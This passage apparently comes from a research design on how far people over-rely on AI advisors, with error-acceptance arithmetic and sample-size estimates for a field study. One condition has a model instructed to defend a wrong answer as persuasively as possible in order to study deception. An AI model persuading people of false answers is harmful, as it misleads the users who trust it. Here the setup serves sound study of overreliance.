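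The group with the adversarial argument is included to study deception. Its members would have the same experience as the first group in the table, except that the wrong answer in the test would come from a model instructed to defend it as persuasively as possible. Any difference between the two groups beyond chance would show how much persuasion adds to the effect of an ordinary error. All participants would learn the correct answers afterwards.

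Suppose people accept 90% of the test errors after using the accurate advisor and 75% after using the poor one. Applying the 75% figure to a 97% accurate system would give 2.25 accepted mistakes per 100 answers, when the better estimate is 2.7. It would also overstate the share of the system's errors that people catch, giving a quarter instead of a tenth.

Five days can't show how people behave after months of use, so a second study would follow people who already rely on a system at work. The researchers would draw a random sample of the answers these people had received, have experts judge them, and look up which ones the people had accepted. If the system were 97% accurate, they would need about 8,200 answers to find the 246 errors required to estimate an 80% overreliance rate to within 5 percentage points. At 20 answers per person, the study would need 410 people, or about 480 if the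 correlation between one person's responses to different errors is 0.3. With 480 people, the experts would have to judge some 9,600 answers, and most of the expense would go to checking correct ones.
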